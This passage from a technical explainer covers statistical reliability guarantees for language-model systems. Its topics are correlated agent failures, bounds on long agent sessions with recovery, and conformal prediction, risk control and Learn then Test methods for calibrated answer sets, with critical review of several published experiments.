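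Changing the model helped in all three designs, but also changing the vendor made no consistent difference. To compare versions, Bhardwaj and colleagues mainly used the log odds ratio. They divided the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded, then took the logarithm, so independence gives 0. In the chain, the log odds ratio was 6.66 for two copies of the same model, 4.88 for two models from the same vendor and 4.67 for models from different vendors. The difference between the last two was well within the margin of error. The overlap measure in the table is lower for models from the same vendor than for models from different vendors, but this is misleading because the smaller model fails much more often and so has many failures that A doesn't share.

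This null result is weaker than it appears. In the parallel design, the log odds ratio was significantly higher for the same vendor than for different vendors, by 0.48 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.94). Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose this measure after seeing the data. They tried only one replacement model of each kind, so they can't say whether vendors matter in general. They also can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker one.

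The agents' failures were associated in every version tested. The association was weakest between models from different vendors working in parallel, but even there the odds that one failed were about 18 times higher if the other had failed. Some missions are probably hard for any model of this size. Using different vendors therefore did not make these agents independent, although the experiment did not test pairs of the strongest current models.

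### What measured overlaps allow one to guarantee

Suppose three workers each succeed on 61% of missions, the rate for Mistral Small in this experiment, and the majority decides. If their failures are independent, the vote succeeds 66.2% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that if failures are as strongly associated as they measured, the vote succeeds about 63% of the time, which removes more than half of the gain from voting. They present this only as an illustration, because the failure rates of single workers and pairs don't determine how often all three fail together.

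Knowing how often pairs of workers fail together narrows the possible failure rate of a majority vote. If each of three workers fails on 39% of missions and nothing else is known, the vote could fail on anywhere from 8.5% to 58.5% of them. The highest rate occurs when failures always come in pairs, so that two failing workers outvote the third. If, in each pair, both workers also fail on 83% of the missions where at least one does, the range is 35% to 43%. That range includes the 39% failure rate of a single worker, so even this measurement doesn't establish that voting helps.

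Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning with a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a quantity under linear constraints. Four components have 16 combinations of success and failure, and the probability of each is an unknown in the program. Tests measure how often each component succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together and, if available, how often each group of three does. Each frequency has a confidence interval, wide enough that all the intervals are correct at once with a probability of at least 95%. The program finds the lowest probability of all four succeeding that is compatible with the intervals. It assumes that the missions are independent and of the same kind, but nothing about how the components depend on each other.

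They applied this to 717 missions on which four copies of the same model had worked. With the ten frequencies for single workers and pairs, the program guaranteed that all four succeed on at least 24.6% of missions. Adding the four frequencies for groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3%. Almost all the remaining gap comes from allowing for the limited number of missions. If the fourteen frequencies were known exactly, the rate at which all four succeed would have to lie between 52.7% and 53.4%.

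The program wasn't necessary here, because all four copies had worked on the same missions and one can count how often they all succeeded. They did so on 53.3% of 717 missions, which gives a usual 95% lower bound of about 50%. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this direct count whenever someone has run the whole system. The program is for components that nobody has yet run together, but measuring how often groups of three succeed already requires running most of the system together. The number of unknowns also doubles with every component, so the method suits only small systems.

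As a shortcut, reliability engineers often fit a model of the dependence between components. They commonly use a one-factor Gaussian copula, which attributes all the dependence to a single hidden influence on every component. In an example by Bhardwaj and colleagues, three components each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The fitted copula gives a 39.2% probability that all three succeed. Another distribution has exactly the same individual and pairwise frequencies, but under it the probability that all three succeed is 33.0%.

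An engineer who sees only these frequencies can't tell the two cases apart. As data accumulate, the confidence interval shrinks around 39.2%, so a lower bound that starts out cautious eventually rises above the true 33.0%. In 200 simulated data sets of 250 missions each, the lower bound was correct 36% of the time instead of the intended 95%. With 2,000 missions each, it was correct 1% of the time. When the simulated data followed the copula, it was correct about 95% of the time at every data set size. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the most unfavorable distribution with the given frequencies, so the simulation shows how badly the shortcut can go wrong. Real systems may well be closer to the copula.

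### Long sessions and recovery

Each step of an agent's session is a component in a chain. If the agent follows its rules at each step with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the probability of completing 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. Without independence, that probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, by the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

Bhardwaj argues that recovery changes this picture fundamentally, by turning exponential decay into linear decay. Let q be the probability that a step complies, and r the probability that the agent recovers in time from a violation. A step then fails for good with a probability of (1 − q)(1 − r). Adding this up over T steps gives

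P(every violation is repaired) ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

With q = 0.99, r = 0.95 and 100 steps, the right-hand side is 0.95, which Bhardwaj compares with 0.366. But it is only a lower bound, and it is linear because it comes from adding up failure probabilities. Under the same independence assumptions, the exact probability is

(1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))ᵀ

and this decays exponentially as well.

| Steps | Without recovery | With recovery, exact | With recovery, linear bound |
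|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.951 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.779 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | practically 0 | 0.368 | 0 |

A 95% recovery rate makes the decay about 20 times slower, so 2,000 steps with recovery are about as risky as 100 without, but the curve has the same shape. Adding up the failure probabilities works equally well without recovery and gives the linear bound 1 − T(1 − q).

The gain depends on r, and Bhardwaj reports recovery rates from 17% to 100% across the seven models. At 17%, the probability of getting through 100 steps rises only from 0.366 to 0.43. The formula also assumes that a failed recovery is independent of the violation before it, which is doubtful if an agent broke a rule because it misread its instructions and then rereads the same instructions. Recovery counts only for soft rules, so an agent that keeps its hard rules with probability 0.99 per step still has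 only a 0.366 chance of keeping them for 100 independent steps.

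## Conformal prediction and conformal risk control, step by step

An engineer who connects components needs a success probability for each one. Ordinary testing measures a component's existing success rate, whereas conformal prediction lets the developer choose a rate, say 90%, and broadens the component's output until it reaches that rate. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, in 2002. It is named for the split between the training data and the calibration set.

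### From scores to a set of answers

In this example, a language model answers multiple-choice questions with four options and gives the options probabilities that add up to 1. The developer has a calibration set of n = 99 questions with known answers and will accept an error rate α of 0.1. The method has four steps.

1. Choose a nonconformity score. A common choice here is 1 minus the option's probability, so an option with probability 0.7 scores 0.3.
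2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each of the 99 calibration questions.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Since 100 × 0.9 = 90, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.86, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.14. When the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.93, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, the set contains one answer. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 it contains three, and with 0.25 for each option it contains all four.

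The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new question along with the n calibration questions. With ten calibration questions and a 90% target, it gives the 10th smallest score, which covers 91% of new answers. The 9th smallest covers 90% of the calibration answers but only 9/11, or 82%, of new ones. A small calibration set also limits how much coverage the method can guarantee while still ruling out any options. For 99.5% coverage with 99 questions, the formula requires the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so the method has to return all four options every time.

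### The rank argument

The set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is no higher than the threshold. Only 100 numbers therefore matter: the 99 calibration scores and the score of the correct answer to the new question, which nobody knows yet. If the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it takes one of the lowest 90 places, so the probability is 90/100. In general, if no two scores are equal,

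P(the set contains the correct answer) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives this proof. The proof uses exchangeability once, in the words "equally likely", and assumes nothing else about the questions or the model, so the method works with any model.

Tied scores can only raise coverage. If a model gave every option of every question the same score, all sets would contain all options and coverage would be 100%. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) extends this limit to scores with ties by adding the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores.

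The developer has to choose the score function without using the calibration set. More precisely, the calibration examples and the new example must be exchangeable given the data that produced the model and the score function. A model that memorized the calibration questions during training violates this condition. The correct answers to those questions get unusually low scores, so the threshold is too low for new questions.

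Choosing between two models by their results on the calibration set also voids the guarantee, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in an exercise for students. If the chosen model did better partly by chance, its scores will tend to be higher on new questions than on the calibration set. A developer should compare models, prompts or ways of scoring on separate data and calibrate only the one selected.

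### What the 90% averages over

Marginal coverage averages over both the new question and the calibration set. If many developers each drew their own 99 calibration questions, set a threshold and answered one new question, at least 90% of them would return a set that contains the correct answer. But a real developer draws one calibration set and uses its threshold for thousands of questions, so the true coverage of that threshold depends on which calibration questions the developer happened to draw.

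If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, Vovk showed that the true coverage of a fixed threshold follows a known distribution:

Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down

Its mean is 1 − l/(n + 1). For a 90% target this gives the following.

| Calibration examples | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
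|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90% | 3 points | 83% to 95% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 point | 88% to 92% |

With 99 examples, 46% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true coverage is below 90%, and 6% produce one below 85%. The guarantee still holds because it applies to the average coverage over all calibration sets. The spread in coverage shrinks as 1/√n, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 examples sufficient for most purposes.

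Because all later answers share the same threshold, their errors are not independent. Depending on which calibration examples were drawn, the threshold makes errors more or less likely throughout a conversation. If each of 20 sets independently contained the correct answer with probability 0.9, all 20 would contain it 12.2% of the time. With a shared threshold from 99 examples, all 20 contain it 14.6% of the time.

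The average over questions can also hide large differences between them, as it did for Adobe's search. The rank argument does not guarantee conditional coverage.

### Losses that come in degrees

Coverage counts each set as right or wrong. This is too crude for the help service's search step when a question needs several manual pages, since finding three of four is better than finding none. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the error rate with the expected value of a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is.

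The developer gives the component a setting λ, where a higher λ means a more cautious output. In the search step, raising λ could lower the relevance a page needs, so that the search returns more pages. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration example i, here the share of needed pages that the search missed. The loss must never exceed a known maximum B, which is 1 in this case, and it must never rise as λ rises. At the most cautious setting it must be no greater than α. Returning more pages can't cause the search to miss more of the needed ones, and returning all pages misses none, so this loss qualifies. The method picks λ̂, the smallest λ for which

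(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and guarantees that the expected loss on a new exchangeable example is at most α.

The proof resembles the rank argument. Suppose the new example's loss were known, and let λ′ be the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. This choice treats all n + 1 examples alike, so by exchangeability they have the same expected loss at λ′, which is at most α. The developer doesn't know the new loss, so the formula replaces it with the worst possible value, B, which makes λ̂ at least as large as λ′. Since the loss never rises with λ, the new example's expected loss at λ̂ is also at most α.

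Split conformal prediction is the special case of conformal risk control in which every loss is 0 or 1. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the formula allows at most nine misses, and the smallest threshold that meets this limit is the 90th smallest score.

Under mild conditions the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so the method is hardly more conservative than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on images. In one test, a model marked growths in pictures of the gut, and the loss was the share of the growth it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In another test, a model listed the objects in a photograph. With 4,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. Both averages are below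 the limit, but with standard deviations this large, many individual splits must have exceeded it.

The guarantee requires that the loss never rises with λ. Suppose the developer instead wants to limit the share of returned pages that are irrelevant. This share falls when the search adds a relevant page and rises when it adds an irrelevant one. For losses that can both rise and fall, the same formula can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. With many settings, one may have a low loss on the calibration set by luck, and the formula may select it. A loss that never rises prevents this, because a setting can have a low calibration loss only if every more cautious setting has one at least as low.

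One remedy is to replace the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but a single bad result at a very cautious setting can raise the loss at every less cautious setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with a variant that applies it to the average loss instead of each individual loss. The variant gives a lower curve, but compares it with α without correcting for a small calibration set.

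*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps. First, a loss that never increases as λ grows makes the choice of λ stable, which means, roughly, that leaving one example out of the calibration data doesn't increase the expected loss on that example. Second, stability implies the bound. A developer with another kind of loss can still get a guarantee by showing in some other way that the choice of λ is stable.

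### A bound for the calibration set in hand

A company that has calibrated its service once may not be satisfied with a bound that averages over calibration sets it never drew. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a stronger promise. Let the risk R(λ) be the expected loss on new prompts with the setting fixed at λ. Their method chooses λ̂ so that

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

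where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. With α = δ = 0.1, at least 90% of calibration sets lead to a setting whose true risk is at most 10%. The method works as follows.

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, start from the hypothesis that its risk is above α. Compute a p-value, which limits how likely such a low average loss on the calibration set would be if that hypothesis were true.
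3. Keep the candidates whose p-values are low enough that the chance of keeping even one bad candidate is at most δ.

The choice of p-value matters a lot when the calibration set is small. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple p-value, exp(−2n(α − R̂)²), when the average calibration loss R̂ is below α. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, even a candidate with no misses gets a p-value of 0.14, so no candidate can pass at δ = 0.1. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a sharper formula that gives the same candidate a p-value of about 0.00003 and allows a candidate to pass with up to four misses.

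The method must also account for the number of candidates, because testing more of them makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each has to pass at a level of 0.001, which allows at most one miss in 99. Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The developer sets an order in advance, usually from the most cautious setting to the least, tests each candidate at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can keep a bad candidate only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

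The loss doesn't have to fall as λ rises, and λ can consist of several thresholds. The developer can also use the same calibration data to choose among the surviving settings, because the guarantee holds for all of them simultaneously. However, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Sometimes no setting survives, in which case the method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) either rejects the task or falls back on a trivial solution, such as returning every possible label.

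The stronger guarantee allows fewer misses on the calibration set. With 1,000 examples, Learn then Test allows 82 misses at α = δ = 0.1, while conformal risk control allows 99. The last column of the table gives the limits for 99 examples.

| Method | What it bounds | Average over | Confidence | Misses allowed in 99 examples, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | The probability that the set lacks the correct answer | New prompts and calibration sets | No separate level, since the average includes the calibration set | 9 |
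| Conformal risk control | The expected value of a bounded loss that never rises with caution | New prompts and calibration sets | No separate level, for the same reason | 9 |
| Learn then Test | The expected value of a loss, which may rise or fall with the setting | New prompts only | At least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set | 4, with δ = 10% |

### Valid sets of little use

A 90% coverage guarantee does not limit how many answers a set contains. If the scores are random numbers, each option of a four-option multiple-choice question enters the set with a probability of about 0.9, whether or not it is correct. The guarantee still holds, but the sets contain about 3.6 options on average.

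Real models have sometimes done no better than random scores. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested LLaMA-13B, an early open model, on 16 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Their score was 1 minus the option's probability, averaged over ten versions of the prompt. In each subject they calibrated on half of the questions, tested on the other half and repeated this for 100 random splits. Average coverage reached the 90% target in every subject. The sets averaged 2.4 options in marketing but 3.7 in formal logic, about as many as random scores would produce. With an 80% target, they averaged 1.6 options in marketing and 3.2 in formal logic, where random scores also give 3.2.

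Set size is still informative. In all 16 subjects, the model's top answer was right more often when the set was small. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) also reports that better models reach the same coverage with smaller sets. A buyer therefore needs the set sizes to tell a good model from a bad one.

The problem grows with the number of possible answers. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) applied the method to predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Their model, Gemma-2B, chooses among 256,000 tokens. The task was to answer questions about short texts, and the correct token was the first one in the reference answer. They used a different score, which adds up the probabilities of all tokens at least as likely as the candidate. After calibration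 on 3,000 examples, each set included the most likely tokens until their probabilities added up to about 98.5%. Coverage on 2,000 new examples was 91.2%, which met the target, but the sets contained 847 tokens on average, and half of them contained more than 612. Kotla and Kotla measure efficiency as the share of the vocabulary that a set leaves out, which gives a score of 99.7%, but a set of 847 candidates for one token is too large to be useful.

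They then removed about 200,000 tokens that are special symbols or that never received a noticeable probability in a separate sample, and lowered the temperature to 0.1, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. This made the sets much smaller, at 4.3 tokens on average, with 89.7% coverage. Removing tokens is sound if the developer does it before calibration. If a correct token survives the removal with probability p, coverage is still at least (1 − α) × p.

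The temperature step is doubtful. Kotla and Kotla chose the temperature from five values on the calibration set itself, which voids the guarantee. Coverage was also only 72.3% at a temperature of 0.05, and 76.4% at 0.1 with the full vocabulary. Temperature affects only the score, and split conformal prediction reaches its target with any score as long as the developer recomputes the threshold. With samples of this size, chance should change coverage by less than one percentage point. Most likely, the threshold did not match the temperature or the software contained an error. The sets of 4.3 tokens are therefore weak evidence that the method can be both valid and useful here. The result of 847 tokens is unaffected because it came before the temperature step.

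A computer can score every entry in a list of 256,000 tokens. But a complete answer can be any text, and Quach and colleagues point out that no program can check the score of every possible text against the threshold.

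## Sets of generated answers with a coverage guarantee

In split conformal prediction, the answers that pass the threshold form a short list for an exam question and an interval for a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can list or compactly describe the set of all texts that pass a threshold. A model behind a commercial interface also returns only one sampled answer at a time, without showing how likely each possible answer is.

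Free text also allows many correct wordings. "Two years", "24 months" and "until the second anniversary of your purchase" may all be right answers to a question about a warranty, and the model divides its probability among them. "Two days" differs from "two years" by one word but is wrong. A calibration set usually holds one reference answer per question, so the developer needs a rule for deciding whether another wording is acceptable. This rule is called the admission function A, where A(y) = 1 if answer y counts as acceptable and 0 otherwise.

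### Sampling until the set is good enough

Conformal language modeling, a method by Quach and colleagues, builds the prediction set from sampled answers instead of searching through all possible texts. It calibrates three thresholds that control the sampling.

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is too low. The score is the model's own probability for the answer, adjusted for length.
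3. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
4. Otherwise add it, and compute a confidence score for the whole set, such as the sum of the quality scores in it.
5. Stop if the confidence score reaches its threshold, or after 20 samples. Otherwise sample again.

If each sample had a known 0.3 probability of being acceptable, independently of the others, the developer could work out when to stop sampling. Six samples would contain at least one acceptable answer 88% of the time, and seven would do so 92% of the time. In practice this probability is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt. The confidence score is a rough substitute for it, and the calibration corrects for the score's errors.

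To calibrate, the developer runs the procedure on labelled prompts with many combinations of the three thresholds. A combination misses on a prompt if the final set contains no acceptable answer. This includes cases where step 2 or 3 discards the only acceptable answer, so the calibration accounts for them. Learn then Test, which can handle several thresholds at once, then selects the combinations whose true miss rate is very probably no higher than a limit ε. With 1,500 prompts, ε = 30% and δ = 5%, a combination passes if it misses on at most about 420 prompts, or 28%. The developer then chooses the passing combination with the best balance of small sets and few wasted samples.

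The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities:

P( P(some y in C(X) has A(y) = 1, given the calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

C(X) is the set the method returns for a new prompt X. The inner probability is over new prompts and the sampling of answers, with the thresholds fixed. The outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set. With ε = 30% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets give thresholds for which C(X) contains an acceptable answer for at least 70% of new prompts. The guarantee, like Learn then Test, requires prompts drawn independently from one distribution.

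Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with models that are far weaker than current ones.

| Task | Model | An answer is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on chest X-rays | An image encoder joined to the small version of GPT-2 | An automatic labeller assigns it the same labels for 14 conditions as the radiologist's report |
| Summaries of news articles | T5-XL, with about 3 billion parameters | Its overlap in wording with a human summary scores at least 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
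| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | It matches a reference answer exactly, apart from capitals, articles and punctuation |

Across 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed at or below the limit in all three tasks. On trivia questions, the sets averaged less than half the size of those from a simple rule that keeps the first k samples. On the two tasks with longer texts, the simple rule gave sets of similar size but often kept sampling after an acceptable answer had appeared.

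The cap of 20 samples limits the coverage that the method can guarantee. If none of the 20 samples is acceptable for a quarter of prompts, no choice of thresholds can bring the miss rate down to 20%, and the method returns no valid setting. In the X-ray examples that Quach and colleagues show, ε is 0.7, so the guarantee is only that at least 30% of sets contain an acceptable report.

### Models that return only text

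The quality score requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, derive a score from the sampled texts alone. They sample ten answers, sort them into groups with the same meaning, and give each answer y the nonconformity score

U(y) = 1 − ½ F(y) − ½ × (1/K) × Σ S(y, yₖ) F(yₖ)

F(y) is the share of samples with the same meaning as y, K is the number of groups, yₖ is one answer from group k, and S is a similarity between 0 and 1 that a separate language model computes. Answers that come up often, or resemble ones that do, get low scores. If seven samples name one cause of a fault, three name another, and the similarity between the two answers is 0.2, the first answer scores 0.46 and the second 0.74. The method then applies split conformal prediction, with the sampled answers as the only candidates.

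Wang and colleagues tested seven models, from LLaMA-2-7B to GPT-3.5-turbo, on four collections of general and medical questions, with one calibration question for every ten test questions. At a 90% target, coverage ranged from 90.2% to 100%. The sets averaged 1.03 answers for LLaMA-3-70B on trivia and 4.28 for LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions.

The proof assumes that at least one sample is correct for every question, in calibration and in use. Wang and colleagues require this of the calibration questions and argue that exchangeability extends it to new ones. But if a developer leaves out the calibration questions on which every sample was wrong, the remaining ones are no longer exchangeable with the questions users ask. The guarantee then applies only to questions for which the model produces a correct sample, and in use nobody knows which those are.

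Their results suggest that the evaluation made the same selection, leaving out questions for which no sampled answer was right. Mistral-7B's most likely answer was right on 39% of the medical exam questions, yet the reported coverage on them was 99.15% with a 99% target. Ten samples from such a model are unlikely to have included a right answer to nearly every question. If each coverage figure comes from a single random split, as the description suggests, nearly half of the 28 combinations of model and dataset should also have fallen slightly below 90% by chance, but none did. Ties between scores can raise coverage, but they are unlikely to have done so in every case.

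### When no sample is right

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, keep the difficult questions in the calibration set. They count the calibration questions for which none of the sampled answers is acceptable. If there are m of these among n questions, the minimum risk level is

m / (n + 1)

No method of choosing among the samples can be expected to miss less often than this, because even a set containing every sample fails on those questions. Above this minimum, Li and colleagues set the threshold with the conformal risk control formula. Their bound therefore holds on average over calibration sets and has no separate δ, although they describe the procedure as learn-then-test.

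Suppose a company calibrates on 2,000 questions and finds no acceptable answer among the samples for 300 of them. The formula for the threshold adds one more miss, so the lowest error rate the company can promise is 301/2,001, or about 15.0%, and no threshold will let it promise 10%. The company can use a better model, sample more answers per question, or accept a weaker promise.

Li and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six datasets of 4,000 questions each, including medical and financial questions, and drew 20 samples per question. Averaged over 100 random splits, coverage was close to or above the target whenever the permitted error rate was above the minimum risk level, and generally fell short when it was below that level. Taking more samples lowered the minimum risk level, but by less and less. Sets shrank steadily as the permitted error rate rose,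 and merging near-identical answers made them smaller still.

The minimum can be very high. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and calibrated for 90% coverage on all questions, including those with no correct answer among the samples. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Set size is the number of different meanings in a set.

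| Dataset | Questions with a right answer among the samples | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

In the last four rows, coverage equals its ceiling. So many calibration questions had no right sample that the threshold rose until it excluded almost nothing. Still, the sets contain fewer than two meanings on average, because the model mostly repeats the same one or two answers, right or wrong. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, coverage averaged 65%. Moving from Qwen3-8B to the 32-billion-parameter version raised the share of questions with a right sample only from 61% to 66%. The strongest current models can presumably answer more of these questions, but their coverage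 will have a ceiling too.

Noorani and colleagues keep the 90% guarantee by allowing a set to include the label "everything else", which stands for all answers that the model did not produce. A set with this label is never wrong, but it tells the user very little, so the aim is to use it only when the right answer is probably missing from the samples. Their method estimates the probability of a missing answer with the Good–Turing formula, which uses the share of samples that occurred exactly once. If most samples occurred only once, the model probably has many more answers that it hasn't yet produced.

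This signal fails when the model is confidently wrong. If a model gives the same false answer 50 times, no sample is one of a kind, so the formula gives an estimate that nothing is missing. Azizi tested the part of the method that builds the sets, without its rule for how many samples to take, and it included "everything else" for 85% of questions. Azizi's own detector applied that label to 46% of questions while still covering 92%, and the right answer was missing in only 57% of the cases where it applied the label. The comparison comes from the detector's developer, but even the better result leaves almost half of the sets open-ended.

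### What the grader accepts

Each of these guarantees is about answers that the admission function accepts. In one of the X-ray examples, the method stopped after three reports, and only the third counted as acceptable. That report described scarring in the right lung, but the scarring was in the left. The automatic labeller doesn't distinguish left from right, so its 14 labels matched. Quach and colleagues point out this error.

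Let η be the probability that a set contains a wrongly accepted answer. If a set contains an accepted answer and no wrongly accepted one, the accepted answer must be right. Therefore

P(the set contains a truly correct answer) ≥ 1 − α − η

Conformal language modeling uses ε in place of α, and its bound holds with confidence 1 − δ. The bound may be too pessimistic, since a wrongly accepted answer does no harm if the set also contains a right one.

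Larger sets tend to have a higher η because they give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the grader accepts 4% of wrong answers, independently of each other. The chance that a set contains a wrongly accepted answer is then 4% with one wrong answer, 15% with four, and 31% with nine. With four wrong answers in each set, a 90% guarantee falls to 75%. If the wrong answers are rewordings of each other, the grader will often treat them alike and η will rise more slowly. Hard questions weaken the guarantee further, since they often produce both the largest sets and the sets without a right answer.

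Quach and colleagues prove that if the developer calibrates with a grader that rejects some correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, the sets still contain a correct answer at the promised rate. However, rejecting correct answers makes the sets larger and raises the minimum risk level, and both effects can be large. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compares automatic graders with human judgments on 115 correct and 26 wrong short answers. Exact matching rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which checks for containment, rejected 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. Two out of 26 is 8%, but with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 25%.

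Developers therefore often use a second language model as the grader. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), a paper on controlling mobile networks, uses a model to check whether a generated report agrees in meaning with the true outcome. Graders vary in quality, and some make the dangerous error of accepting wrong answers. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025), people checked 100 verdicts from each of three models on answers to school mathematics problems. Gemma-2-27B had a false-acceptance rate of 15% and rejected no correct answers. GPT-4o accepted no wrong answers, but its false-rejection rate was 10%. Every error involved units of measurement. The same Gemma model had a false-acceptance rate of 4% on general knowledge questions, so developers can't assume that a grader's error rate on one kind of question holds for another. These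 models date from 2024, and newer ones may grade better.

An experiment can't reveal these errors if it uses the same grader for calibration and testing. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system in which a language model judges answers and abstains when it is too uncertain. Its risk bound held with exact matching, word overlap and a language model as the admission function. The system settled the most cases with the language model, because the other two functions rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording. But each bound limits errors as the chosen grader counts them, so these results don't show which grader was right. Li and colleagues accept an answer if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.7, and also report results for 0.6 and 0.5. The minimum risk level falls as the threshold is lowered, although the answers are the same. Two sentences that differ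 only in a number or a "not" can score as very similar on such a measure.

The admission function may also check something other than correctness. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (2025) has a model write logic programs to solve reasoning puzzles, and accepts any program that the solver can parse. This check is almost error-free, but it guarantees only that the set probably contains a program with valid syntax, which may still give the wrong solution.

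A company can measure η instead of guessing it. Quach and colleagues consider the judgment of real users, or a majority vote of human annotators, the most reliable admission function, but an expensive one. A cheaper method is to calibrate with an automatic grader and have people check the accepted answers in a random sample of the finished sets. If they check 300 sets and find no wrongly accepted answer, η is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

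### Using a set of five answers

Suppose the help service returns five different answers to a question, and its answer sets are guaranteed to contain a right answer 90% of the time. If at most one of the five is right, a customer who picks at random gets a right answer 18% of the time. The chance may be lower, because the 90% is an average over all questions, and the ones that produce five answers are probably harder than most.

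Choosing the answer with the best (lowest) score from each set helps a little, though the conformal guarantee doesn't cover this choice. When Wang and colleagues did this, accuracy was 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points higher than with the model's single most likely answer. On medical exam questions, Mistral-7B improved from 38.7% to 43.9%.

A set of answers is most useful to someone who can recognize the right answer more easily than produce it. A programmer with a good test suite can run five candidate programs and keep the one that passes. A radiologist can compare five draft reports with the X-ray, though reading five drafts may take longer than writing one report. A customer asking about a warranty usually can't tell which answer is right, so the set would be of little use to them. Li and colleagues cite research in which prediction sets helped people make decisions, but neither their own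 experiments nor ConU's involved users.

The company could send single answers straight to customers and pass larger sets to its staff. This works to the extent that small sets tend to be right, as they were for multiple-choice questions. With free text, a small set can also mean that the model keeps making the same mistake. Azizi tried a simpler rule based only on how strongly the samples agree. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, its sets averaged 1.02 answers, and only 33% contained a right one. Azizi warns that users may trust generated answers too readily if developers present such sets as having 90% coverage.

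## Removing doubtful claims and declining to answer

A customer who can't tell which of five answers is right needs a single answer with its own guarantee. A service can provide one by deleting the answer's least certain claims, or by declining to answer when the whole answer is doubtful.

### Deleting claims below a threshold

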